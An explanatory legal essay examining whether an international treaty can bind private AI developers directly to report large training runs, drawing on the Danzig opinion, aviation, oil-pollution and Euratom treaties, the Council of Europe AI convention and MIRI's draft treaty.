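# Can a treaty bind private AI developers directly? The legal basis for company reporting duties

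## The three legal questions behind a company's duty to report

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds them in international law. Several proposals for governing advanced AI would use a treaty to have developers' largest training runs reported to an international body. A training run is the computation that produces or updates an AI model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Private companies do much of this training, so anyone drafting a reporting duty has to know whether a treaty can bind a company by itself or whether each country must first pass a law.

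The size of a training run is an imperfect trigger for reporting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it "sometimes a proxy for risk" and cite two legal texts that had already used it, the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. A report also proves little on its own. In their scheme, inspectors compare the declared figure with what they find about how many chips a data centre holds and what those chips have been used for.

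### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. The United States never ratified it, but Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress, that American courts and the executive branch generally accept it as a statement of customary law, the practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Under Article 2 of the Convention, a document is a treaty if the states meant to bind themselves, whether it is called a "convention", a "protocol" or an "agreement". American lawyers reserve the word "treaty" for agreements that two-thirds of the Senate has approved and call those that a president concludes without that vote "executive agreements", but both kinds are treaties in international law.

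Negotiators settle a text, and states then sign it. Where the treaty calls for ratification, signing does not yet oblige a state to perform it. A signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and even that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join. A state consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, usually by filing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes the interval between signing and ratification as time for a government to win approval at home and pass whatever legislation the treaty needs. Finally, the treaty enters into force, normally on a condition set in its own text. A state becomes a party only when it has consented and the treaty is in force for it.

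The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, shows how much time can pass between these steps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's public treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories up to June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council member states. The EU is not a member state. As of June 2026, the convention therefore had no parties, and nobody was bound to perform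 it.

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention obliges the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their own law as an excuse for not doing so. A state is therefore in breach even if the reason is that its parliament never passed the necessary statute. The Irish government's *How international law works* says that no superior authority enforces these rules and that treaties apply only to the states that have consented to them. This need for consent is the main reason treaties normally address states. A state can sign and ratify a treaty and answer to the other parties for what it does, but the Vienna Convention sets out no procedure for a company to do any of these things.

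### Two clauses and one developer

A drafter who wants large training runs reported can write the duty in two ways. The state-addressed clause puts it on governments:

> Each Party shall require every developer under its jurisdiction to notify the Secretariat 30 days before a training run above 10^26 operations.

The company-addressed clause leaves governments out of the sentence:

> A developer shall notify the Secretariat 30 days before a training run above 10^26 operations.

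The Secretariat is the international treaty body that receives the reports. Published proposals tend towards the first pattern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty in which "each Party shall report" every run above a much lower threshold, 10^22 operations, before it begins, including runs by any entity within the Party's jurisdiction. The legal obligation falls on the state whether it sends the report itself, as in this draft, or requires the company to send it, as in the model clause above.

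An imaginary developer, Larkfield, plans to start a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 October in a country that is party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so Larkfield's run would be about 75 times as large. Their draft rates one Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. If 100,000 of these chips sustained half that speed, the run would take about 70 days.

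Under the state-addressed clause, Larkfield's duty depends on its country's statutes. If the legislature has passed a law that repeats the clause, the company must notify the Secretariat by 1 September. If the legislature has passed no such law, and no older law covers the case, Larkfield can legally start on 1 October without notifying anyone, though its government is then in breach of the treaty.

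Under the clause addressed to companies, Larkfield seems to have the same deadline from the treaty alone, whatever its legislature has done. Most of the law on this subject concerns whether Larkfield really has that deadline.

Both wordings attach the duty to a plan, because the run would pass 10^26 operations only around its twenty-third day, more than seven weeks after the notice fell due. Proving a violation would therefore mean proving what the developer planned, and the best evidence of that is in its own files. Both wordings also need a rule for the first month after the treaty takes effect. Unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty does not bind them over events before its entry into force, so if this one took effect on 15 September, Larkfield's deadline would already have passed.

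### Three questions that people run together

"Is the company bound?" sounds like one question. It contains three, and a clause can pass one and fail the next.

1. **The international question.** Does the treaty create a duty for the company itself in international law, so that Larkfield, and not only its government, commits a breach by staying silent?
2. **The domestic question.** Is the duty law inside the country where the company operates, so that a judge there would treat it as a rule that applies to Larkfield?
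3. **The enforcement question.** Can anyone enforce it there? Some official or court must have the power to act, and there must be a penalty to impose.

Wording that addresses companies does not settle even the international question of whether a treaty binds them directly. Vázquez (2005), in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, argues that treaty language which seems to put obligations on private parties often only requires member states to recognise those obligations in their own law. Vázquez finds no conceptual obstacle to a treaty that binds companies directly, but states have written very few.

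A company can also have a reporting duty under domestic law but none under international law. Larkfield would be in this position if its country passed a statute that copied the state-addressed clause word for word. Vázquez observes that where international law reaches companies only through states, managers formally need to attend only to the domestic law of the places where they operate. A cautious firm may do more, since some countries will have legislated and customers may care.

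A hurried draft is most likely to fail on enforcement. Neither model clause names a penalty, an inspector or a court. A judge might accept that the company-addressed clause is the law of the land and still have no fine to impose on Larkfield. A statute passed under the state-addressed clause can supply these provisions, but legislators could forget to include them.

### The vocabulary of the domestic question

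Lawyers in different systems have different words for the passage from treaty to national law, and the words are not interchangeable.

*Implementing legislation* is a national law, new or existing, that puts a treaty into effect inside a country. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors through the AI Act, which it had adopted two years earlier.

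The labels *dualist* and *monist* describe whole legal systems. In a dualist system, a treaty binds the state internationally but has no force in domestic law until a national law incorporates it. In a monist system, a ratified treaty is already part of the law that courts apply. The Rule of Law Education Centre's *Monist and Dualist Legal Systems* gives Australia as an example of a dualist system and France as an example of a monist one. These labels are approximate. *Dissolution of dualism* argues that dualism no longer describes British constitutional law well, although the United Kingdom is usually treated as a standard example of a dualist state.

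In American usage, a treaty provision is *self-executing* if US courts apply it as law without further action by Congress. The term applies to individual provisions, so one treaty can contain some that are self-executing and some that are not. Mulligan explains that a provision that is not self-executing still binds the United States internationally, and that the country may be in default if the provision needs a statute and Congress doesn't enact one.

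The EU law term is *direct effect*, which *60 years of Van Gend & Loos* (Mańko, 2023) explains as the ability of individuals to claim rights under EU law and enforce them in national courts. The usual test is whether a provision is "sufficiently clear, precise and unconditional" (University of Florida, 2022). To rely on a reporting duty against a company, somebody would also need *horizontal* direct effect, which is direct effect against a private party instead of a public authority.

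### Why address the company at all

If governments are the natural addressees, the company-addressed clause needs a reason. The obvious one is speed, though the clause saves less time than it seems to. Larkfield's duty would begin on the day the treaty entered into force for its country, without waiting for a bill to pass. But a government that passes its law between signature and ratification loses no time under the state-addressed clause. Neither clause speeds up ratification itself, which took the first ratifier of the Council of Europe convention twenty months. Governments in a hurry can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows that for either clause.

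Uniformity is a better argument. Thirty legislatures will write thirty statutes, and small differences between them will decide who has to report. Suppose Larkfield builds its model in four stages of 0.75 × 10^26 operations each. A country that adds the stages together gets 3 × 10^26 and expects a notice, while one that counts each stage as a separate run finds nothing above the threshold. Detailed definitions in the treaty would remove much of this inconsistency under the state-addressed clause too. Scher and colleagues, for instance, specify that operations count either at a standard numerical precision or in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher total. But treaty definitions cannot ensure that countries set the same penalties or enforce the rules equally strictly.

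Advocates of direct corporate duties also distrust legislatures. Vázquez describes their reasons: some governments are corrupt, some are weaker than the companies they regulate, and some will relax their rules to attract investment. A country that hosts one large AI developer and hopes to attract another fits the last description reasonably well. Vázquez compares the change these advocates want to the United States' replacement of the Articles of Confederation with the Constitution. Under the Articles, the central government could give orders only to the states, which frequently ignored them. The Constitution let it address individuals directly and provided federal courts to make them comply. The company-addressed clause would likewise bind companies directly, but it doesn't provide courts to enforce their duties.

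Vázquez's main objection follows from this. As long as only states answer for breaches, each government ultimately controls whether its companies comply, because a company has little to fear beyond the penalties its own state has enacted. Direct duties with effective international enforcement would remove that control, and Vázquez expects states to resist them strongly. Direct duties without enforcement would probably be ignored, and would weaken respect for international law. The argument concerned human rights norms, some of them as open-ended as fair wages. States might resist a reporting duty less, because a notice with a date, a number and an address is a much smaller burden on a company and its government. But a reluctant state could still join the treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state, unless the treaty forbids the reservation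 or it would be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A few reservations to the clause addressed to companies would undo the uniformity that was the best reason for choosing it.

Addressing the clause to companies also makes it less clear who has failed to comply. Suppose Larkfield sends no notice by 1 September. Under the state-addressed clause, the other parties can ask Larkfield's government to show them the law it promised. Under the company-addressed clause, that government can answer that it promised no law and that the clause is about developers. The other parties would then have to argue that a duty written for companies implicitly obliges each state to give it effect in domestic law.

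## Whether a treaty can place duties on a company in international law

Lawyers usually approach the question of whether a treaty can bind private persons by starting with *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig* (1928), an advisory opinion about railway officials' pay. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that treaties ordinarily create no rights or duties for private persons, but can do so if the states that made them intended it.

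### The railway officials of Danzig

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles made Danzig, now the Polish city of Gdańsk, a Free City under the League of Nations, and a further treaty gave Poland control of its railways. In October 1921 Danzig and Poland signed an agreement setting the terms on which Danzig's railway officials would enter Polish service. Officials who thought Poland owed them money under those terms wanted to sue the Polish Railways Administration in Danzig's courts. In 1927 the League's High Commissioner in the city decided that they could sue under their contracts of service, but that the 1921 agreement was not part of those contracts. Danzig appealed, and the League's Council asked the Court for its opinion.

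Poland argued, as Larkfield's lawyers would today, that a treaty creates rights and duties only between the states that conclude it. It said the agreement could apply to individuals only through Polish legislation, and that Poland had passed none to incorporate it. If Poland had broken the agreement, it argued, it was responsible only to Danzig. Danzig replied that the two governments had meant the agreement to form part of the officials' terms of employment, and that its substance mattered more than its form.

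The Court accepted Poland's general rule that a treaty "cannot, as such, create direct rights and obligations" for private persons, but added that the parties may intend to adopt "definite rules creating individual rights and obligations and enforceable by the national courts". A court looks for that intention in the treaty's text and in how the parties have applied it.

In this case the evidence favoured Danzig. Several articles of the agreement were specific enough to produce money claims. The article on discipline was stronger evidence, because it let Poland write its own disciplinary law for the officials but required the parties to amend the agreement to match. That would have been pointless if Polish law alone governed the officials. On the day Poland took over the railways, the two sides also signed a memorandum recognising that the agreement was in full force. The Court concluded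 that the officials could sue under the agreement.

Courts still use the opinion, and the English Court of Appeal cited it in 2005 in a dispute between an oil company and Ecuador, according to the case digest *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig Case (the Beamtenabkommen)*. But it supports the clause addressed to companies less than the quoted words may suggest. The officials were claiming rights against an arm of a state that had signed the agreement. The Court also mentioned obligations, but it did not have to decide whether a treaty had imposed a duty on a private company that had signed no agreement. Its formula is also ambiguous, because rules that "the Parties" adopt and national courts enforce could be rules the treaty creates by itself or rules each state promises to put into its own law. Nollkaemper (2012), in *The role of national courts in inducing compliance*, calls the doctrine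 undeveloped and writes that in the late 1950s national courts' handling of treaties still depended on it and on various constitutional provisions.

### Why the rule on third states does not protect Larkfield

A company's lawyers might instead cite the Vienna Convention. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 allows an obligation only if the parties intended one and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. For rights, Article 36 presumes that the third state agrees. Larkfield has neither signed nor accepted anything, so it seems to be an outsider that the treaty cannot bind.

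However, Article 2 defines a third state as a state that is not a party, and Larkfield is not a state. The reason for the rule doesn't apply to companies either. States are legally equal, so a group of them cannot legislate for another. A company is not its government's equal, and the government regularly imposes duties on it without its consent. If a government can do that alone, it is hard to see why it could not do so jointly with other governments. These articles don't support the case for direct duties either, because they don't deal with companies. The answer therefore depends on the parties' intention, as in the Danzig case.

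Articles 34 to 36 matter if Larkfield operates in a country that has not joined the treaty. That country would have no duty to regulate the company or pass on its reports. The parties could regulate Larkfield only if they had jurisdiction over it themselves, for instance because it sold its models on their territory.

### Who enforces the treaties that name private persons

Several treaties now in force set out what a private person owes or must do. They differ in who acts when that person disobeys.

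The wording of the Montreal Convention of 1999, on airline liability, is close to that of the company-addressed clause. Under Article 17, "the carrier is liable" when an accident on board kills or injures a passenger. No international body enforces this liability. Under Article 33, the passenger or the family sues in a national court, for example where the airline has its principal place of business or where the journey was due to end. Vázquez examined very similar words in the Warsaw Convention, Montreal's predecessor, and concluded that they place no obligation on airlines in international law, but oblige states to have their courts apply the treaty's rules when a passenger sues. On this reading, the airline owes the money under whatever national law gives the treaty force.

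For insurance, the same convention addresses its wording to states. Under Article 50, "States Parties shall require their carriers to maintain adequate insurance". A plausible reason is that an injured passenger has a strong incentive to sue for compensation, but hardly anyone will go to court to make an airline buy a policy, so a government has to enforce the requirement. A duty to report a training run is similar, because nobody suffers a loss on the day Larkfield fails to send its notice. Gáspár-Szilágyi (2015), in *The 'Horizontal Direct Effect' of EU International Agreements*, reports research consistent with this explanation, in which national courts apply treaty rules between private parties, such as those of Montreal and Warsaw, more willingly than rules that involve the public functions of government.

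The oil-pollution conventions are closer to the AI case, because one of them requires companies to pay an international body. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's owner liable for pollution damage. Victims sue in the courts of the country where the damage happened, and states must keep uninsured tankers from trading. A companion treaty, the Fund Convention, sets up an international fund for losses that the shipowner does not cover. Article 10 requires anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year to contribute. If an oil company falls behind on its contributions, Article 13 requires the Fund's director to pursue it for payment. Article 2 requires every state party to recognise the Fund as a legal person that can sue in that state's courts.

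The Fund Convention places the duty to pay on companies and the duty to report on governments. Article 15 requires each government to give the Fund the names of the companies above the threshold and the quantities they received. A government whose failure to report costs the Fund money is liable for the loss. Neither model clause for AI has a similar arrangement.

International criminal law is the clearest example of duties that apply directly to private persons, without relying on national law. The trials at Nuremberg after the Second World War covered war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the defendants included managers of the industrial firms Farben, Flick and Krupp. Crimes against humanity were punishable even if domestic law had allowed the acts. The tribunals could try only natural persons, so the firms themselves never stood trial, although Vázquez notes that one judgment described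 certain violations as "committed by Farben". The International Criminal Court can also try only natural persons, and a French proposal in 1998 to let it try companies as well failed. There has been at least one small exception. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the UN had helped to set up, fined a newspaper company 6,000 euros for contempt after it published information about supposed confidential witnesses.

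The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which created the European Atomic Energy Community, is probably the nearest existing model for a treaty clause that places duties directly on companies. Articles 41 and 42 require companies to notify the European Commission of large nuclear investments three months before they sign supply contracts or start the work, and Article 78 requires operators to declare the technical characteristics of their installations. The Commission can itself impose sanctions on companies that breach the nuclear safeguards rules, which include Article 78. These sanctions range from a warning to the withdrawal of nuclear material.

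The UN Security Council can create duties without a new treaty, because the UN Charter obliges member states to carry out its decisions. To change what private persons do, the Council usually addresses governments. Resolution 1540 of 2004, for instance, requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Occasionally the Council addresses a non-state group directly, as it did in Resolution 1214 of 1998, which demanded that the Taliban stop sheltering terrorists. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo. The judges held that the Council's intent determines whom a resolution binds, which is much the same test as in the Danzig opinion.

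National governments and the EU enforce UN Security Council sanctions against companies. A company on a UN sanctions list loses access to its bank account because national or EU law orders the bank to freeze it. The Council could order AI developers to report their training runs, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, could each veto the order.

### What the scholars disagree about

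The academic debate over corporate duties is mostly about human rights. Steven Ratner (2001), in *Corporations and Human Rights*, proposed a general theory in which a company's duties depend on its ties to the government, its connection with the people affected, the right at stake, and the position inside the company of whoever committed the abuse. Ratner saw "no theoretical bar" to such duties, a remark Vázquez quotes with approval. Kamminga (2004), in *Corporate Obligations under International Law*, likewise found no objection in principle, and Carrillo-Santarelli (2015), in *The Necessity and Possibility of a Binding Approach*, argues that international law permits the creation of such duties. John Knox (2008), in *Horizontal Human Rights Law*, was more reserved. Knox argues that international law mostly leaves governments to specify what private persons owe one another, and imposes duties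 on them directly only for a few grave abuses.

Legal writers disagree about how many direct duties exist and whether more would do any good. The count depends largely on definitions. Some writers treat any treaty that requires states to punish companies as a source of corporate obligations. Vázquez calls a duty direct only if a company that breaks it violates international law itself. By that standard, the treaty against bribing foreign officials places no direct duty on companies, because it obliges states to make such bribery a crime.

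One way to test the definitions is to imagine that a country has repealed the relevant national law. If it repealed all its statutes on war crimes, a company director who had committed one would still be guilty of an international crime, and a tribunal could punish it later. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda both had power over acts that predated them. If Britain repealed the legislation behind the Montreal Convention, a passenger could no longer rely on the convention in a British court, and Britain, not the airline, would be in breach. Oil importers would be somewhere in between, because the Fund Convention would still describe them as contributors but the Fund could not collect from them in a British court. Vázquez's narrow definition separates these cases correctly, and a drafter needs to know which of them the new clause will resemble.

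Whether more direct duties would help depends partly on what governments will accept. In 2003 a UN sub-commission approved a set of draft *Norms* that listed what transnational corporations "shall" do for human rights. Business groups objected that the document would move responsibility for human rights from governments to companies. The UN Commission on Human Rights shelved it in April 2004, which Vázquez attributes largely to that opposition. Kamminga pointed out in response to the objection that the drafters meant companies' obligations to supplement those of states, not replace them. The same answer could be given for training runs, since a treaty can contain both model clauses.

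### The UN treaty on business and human rights

Governments have since tried again with a binding treaty. The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group in 2014, on a proposal from Ecuador and South Africa. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty* lists the five drafts the group's chair has issued, from the "Zero Draft" of 2018 to the "Updated Draft" of 2023.

A 2017 outline, written before the first draft, had a separate heading for the obligations of companies, but the drafts dropped it. In the Updated Draft, as in earlier drafts, the operative duties fall on "State Parties". Article 6 requires governments to make companies carry out human rights due diligence, which means identifying and addressing the harm their business may do. The companies' own responsibility to respect human rights appears in the preamble, which creates no obligation by itself.

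The working group had not replaced the 2023 Updated Draft by its October 2025 session. The chair had suggested new wording for Articles 4 to 11, which include prevention and legal liability, but the United Nations programme for the session kept the 2023 text, with states' proposed changes, as the basis for the talks. Sixty-three states took part, according to *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) by CIDSE, an alliance of Catholic development agencies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Day 3 Wednesday 22 October* shows that, after eleven years of negotiation, it was still disputed whom one provision addressed. Article 16.3 calls for special attention to business activities in conflict-affected areas, and Japan and the EU found it unclear whether the obligation was for states or for companies. Anyone drafting an AI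 clause risks the same ambiguity.

At that session, the chair announced plans to finish the treaty within two years, according to ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026). But only 35 states attended the last preparatory consultation, in May 2026, and Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* describes them as divided. Shortly before the October 2026 session, CIDSE (2026) was still setting out what the next draft should contain. It asked negotiators to put substance before speed and wanted companies held accountable "under State regulation".

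This history fits Vázquez's prediction that states will resist direct duties on companies. It is weaker evidence that they would resist a single reporting duty, because the UN treaty would cover all kinds of business and a wide range of rights. States did accept direct duties in the Euratom Treaty and the Fund Convention, but those duties were narrow, and each treaty created an institution that needed the information or the money.

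### What the company-addressed clause achieves

Without such a clause, Larkfield would have no duty in general international law to report its training run. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes one of the more ambitious arguments about existing law, that the precautionary principle and the right to life already require regulation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Even under this argument, the obligation falls on states, so the company's duty would have to come from the treaty's wording.

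The company-addressed clause has a reasonable chance under the Danzig test, since a notice to the Secretariat 30 days before a run is at least as definite as a rule about railway pay. But the airline conventions are definite too, and Vázquez warns that an unexpressed understanding among the parties could rebut the natural reading of such words. An explicit statement would remove the doubt:

> The obligation in this Article binds developers directly under international law, whether or not a Party has enacted it. Each Party shall also give effect to it in national law.

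The second sentence is there because the first alone could leave nobody answerable in practice. International law does not normally attribute a private company's conduct to its government. A government can become responsible for private conduct by endorsing it, as Iran did after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. But if Larkfield's government merely did nothing about the missing notice, only Larkfield would be in breach of the clause addressed to companies. The other parties could not take Larkfield to the International Court of Justice, which hears cases only between states. Some companies, including deep-seabed miners, do answer to an international tribunal, but they accept this by signing contracts.

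Even with no court to enforce it, a direct duty would have some value, because Larkfield's lawyers could no longer tell the board that the treaty bound only the government. The clause would also matter if the parties created a court later. International law generally forbids retroactive punishment, so a tribunal founded three years after Larkfield missed a reporting deadline could penalise the company only if the clause had already bound it at the time. Vázquez draws this point from the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. Those tribunals dealt with mass atrocities, though, and governments seem very unlikely to create one over a late notice.

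Drafters who want a penalty from the first day must put it in the treaty and say who imposes it. They could copy Euratom and let the treaty body punish companies itself, but Euratom's members already share a legislature and a court, and most parties to an AI treaty would not. The oil fund's method would require less of the parties, because the treaty body would sue Larkfield in an ordinary national court. In a dualist country such as Britain, however, the treaty body could sue only if a statute gave the treaty effect in national law, and the clause addressed to companies was meant to make that statute unnecessary.

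## Whom existing AI treaties and drafts address

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and the most detailed treaty drafts published by AI safety researchers place their duties on governments. None would give Larkfield a reporting duty of its own. A few of their clauses address companies directly, but some of these appear to do so by accident.

### The Framework Convention, article by article

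Almost every operative article of the Framework Convention begins with "Each Party shall". Article 1 requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the convention. According to the Council of Europe's official commentary, the *Explanatory Report* (2024), the word "maintain" lets a party rely on laws it already has, and the measures may include guidance, circulars and other steps with no legal force. A government could therefore carry out much of the convention without passing a statute.

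Article 3 sorts AI activities by who carries them out. Paragraph 1(a) covers public authorities and private actors "acting on their behalf". If a ministry hired Larkfield to run a benefits system, the ministry's government would have to make sure that Larkfield's work complied with the convention.

Everything else that companies do falls under paragraph 1(b), which is much looser. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from private actors' AI activities and file a declaration in which it explains how. It can either apply the convention's main chapters to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". The Explanatory Report adds that neither option necessarily requires new legislation and that voluntary measures may be enough.

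The option of applying the main chapters to private actors is addressed to governments. A government that chooses it promises the other parties that it will hold companies to the convention's principles, but the companies' own duties still come from that government's law. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of the treaty's scope and drafting, Stoyanova concludes that the convention regulates private actors only indirectly and that the two options are hard to tell apart.

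By October 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had made a declaration, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the main chapters to private actors, while Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU made the same choice as Norway, but only for companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, which does not include training a model. The other signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can wait until they ratify, and any party can amend its declaration later. Article 34 forbids every reservation except one for federal states, but this limits governments little because Article 3 already lets them decide how far to apply the treaty's obligations to companies.

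The convention would probably not cover Larkfield's training run. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If Larkfield later released the model, the drafters intended the model to comply in principle, including in its design and development. That would be too late for a notice due 30 days before training began. Separate provisions exempt national defence and activities that protect a party's national security interests.

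The "Reporting obligation" in Article 24 falls on governments. Each party must tell the Conference of the Parties, within two years of joining, what it has done to give effect to Article 3. Article 25(2) is more useful because it requires parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate", including about risks that have arisen in research or in the private sector. The research exclusion expressly leaves this duty intact. A government could use Article 25(2) to pass on what it knew about a large training run, but Article 25 doesn't oblige developers to tell governments anything.

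### How companies dropped out of the text

The negotiators began with something closer to direct regulation, and Stoyanova traces the change through the published drafts. A feasibility study in December 2020 had compared an ordinary convention, which would set concrete duties and rights for individuals, and a framework convention, which would set broad principles. It gave three arguments for a framework: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

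The first draft, from June 2022, nevertheless defined an "AI provider" and an "AI user", and covered AI activities by both public and private actors. It also gave people affected by AI specific rights, such as access to records and human review. A revised draft published in February 2023 was much the same. The draft of July 2023 removed the definitions, the reference to private actors and most of the rights. It kept the right of "any person" to know that they were interacting with an AI system, but the final Article 15 only requires each party to "seek to ensure" that people are told, "as appropriate for the context".

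Stoyanova describes the early drafts as regulating private actors directly. Those drafts might not have passed Vázquez's stricter test, under which a rule binds a company directly only if the company itself violates international law by breaking it. A clause that extends a treaty to private activities can still leave each state to impose the duties.

It is not clear who wanted the change. The drafting group met in confidence, and in April 2025 the committee's secretariat told Stoyanova that states' positions were not public. Civil society groups complained that the participation of non-member states such as the United States had weakened the safeguards. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Without the negotiating record,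 nobody outside the negotiations can say whether governments objected to direct duties on companies or just wanted a shorter and vaguer treaty. The outcome matches that of the UN negotiations on business and human rights.

### Who has ratified it

Secondary sources contradict one another about the convention's status. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly states that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. In October 2026 the Dutch government's database still listed the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and did not list France at all. The Council of Europe's own page on the convention names the EU as the only party, although strictly speaking a treaty that is not yet in force has no parties.

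Even if the four missing ratifications all arrived on 15 December 2026, the convention would not bind anyone until 1 April 2027, because it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

China did not take part in the negotiations. According to the Council of Europe's Treaty Office, such a state can join only after the convention is in force, by invitation, and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. So for now the convention cannot apply to Chinese developers, even indirectly through their government.

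### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in the United States, wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. One of the two versions of its draft treaty is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI admits that it is "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text as an illustration. It is still the most useful text for a drafter because it has full clauses on training runs.

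Article IV commits each party not to conduct training runs above 10^24 operations and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Each party must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, both its own and its companies', in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency. Larkfield's planned run is 300 times the 10^24 limit, so its government would have to stop it. On the 100,000 chips imagined earlier, the run would pass the reporting threshold in under four minutes and reach the limit in under six hours.

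The report works more like a permit application than a notice. It must contain all the training code and an estimate of the operations, and the party must give agency staff supervised access to all the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. The party can appeal against excessive delay, but Larkfield cannot, even though the delay would cost it money.

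The code and data belong to the company, so a government could not perform Article IV without some legal power to obtain them. Article IV does not mention such a power. Article IX comes closer, because it requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency, impose penalties and "enact or amend legal statutes as necessary". But these penalties are for "Restricted Research", a category that includes better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Article IX does not mention unreported training runs, so a party could comply fully with it and still have no fine for a developer that hid a run of 10^23 operations. A treaty that borrows from this draft should extend the duty to enact penalties to Article IV.

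Article III lets the agency's Director-General change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the agency's Executive Council approves it. The Council decides by majority vote if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. These changes alter what each party must report. Whether they also alter Larkfield's duties depends on how its national law refers to the threshold, which is subject to constitutional limits.

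Several clauses in the draft do not fit the "Each Party shall" pattern:

- **Small runs.** "Each Party, and entities within its jurisdiction" may conduct runs below 10^22 operations without oversight. Companies are a subject of this sentence, but all it gives them is a permission.
- **Pause orders.** If monitoring turns up worrying capabilities, the agency can "issue an order to pause a training run". Article IV does not say who receives the order. If it went straight to Larkfield, the company could ask what law obliged it to obey.
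- **Secrecy agreements.** Under Article X, contract terms that limit protected whistleblowing "shall be void and unenforceable". An employee whom Larkfield sued for breaking a non-disclosure agreement would want a national court to apply that sentence as it stands. Of all the clauses in the draft, this one has the best claim to be a definite rule for private persons of the kind the Danzig court had in mind.
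- **Protective actions.** Article XII permits parties, as a last resort, to act against "a State or other actor" that is trying to build superintelligence, with measures that include cyber sabotage and military force. A company could lose its data centre under a treaty that placed no duty on it.

One annotation goes further than the draft, suggesting that parties might explore extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. That would create a direct duty under international law, but for individuals rather than companies, and for conduct much graver than failing to file a notice.

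The other version, in a November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues, has the same two thresholds and also addresses the reporting duty to states, but its Executive Council has different members. The website draft gives the council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In the paper, the council starts with only the United States and China and can add others later. A Canadian developer's reporting threshold might then depend on a council in which Canada had no seat. Canada's parliament might be reluctant to pass a statute that automatically adopted the council's changes to the threshold.

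### Proposals without treaty clauses

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, as a list of provisions without full treaty wording. They had reviewed earlier plans, whose computing thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Their proposal would let AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, set the threshold. The institutes would audit models above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that development paused.

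Most items on the list are instructions with no subject, such as "Require model audits", so their wording alone does not show whom they address. The last item gives states "ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions". The treaty would therefore be addressed to states, which would regulate companies through national rules.

This proposal would require cloud providers, which rent out computing power, rather than the developer to tell a designated authority how much each customer had used. One advantage is that the company reporting is not the one with something to hide. If Larkfield rented its chips, the authority would learn about the run from the provider, though probably after it had started, since the provider reports computing power already used. If Larkfield owned its data centre, no provider would report the run, and the proposal would depend on its other checks, such as customs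 data, satellite monitoring and inspections.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify states instead of companies. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The duty stays on governments, but unlike the two model clauses, the plan gives them a commercial reason to pass the necessary laws.

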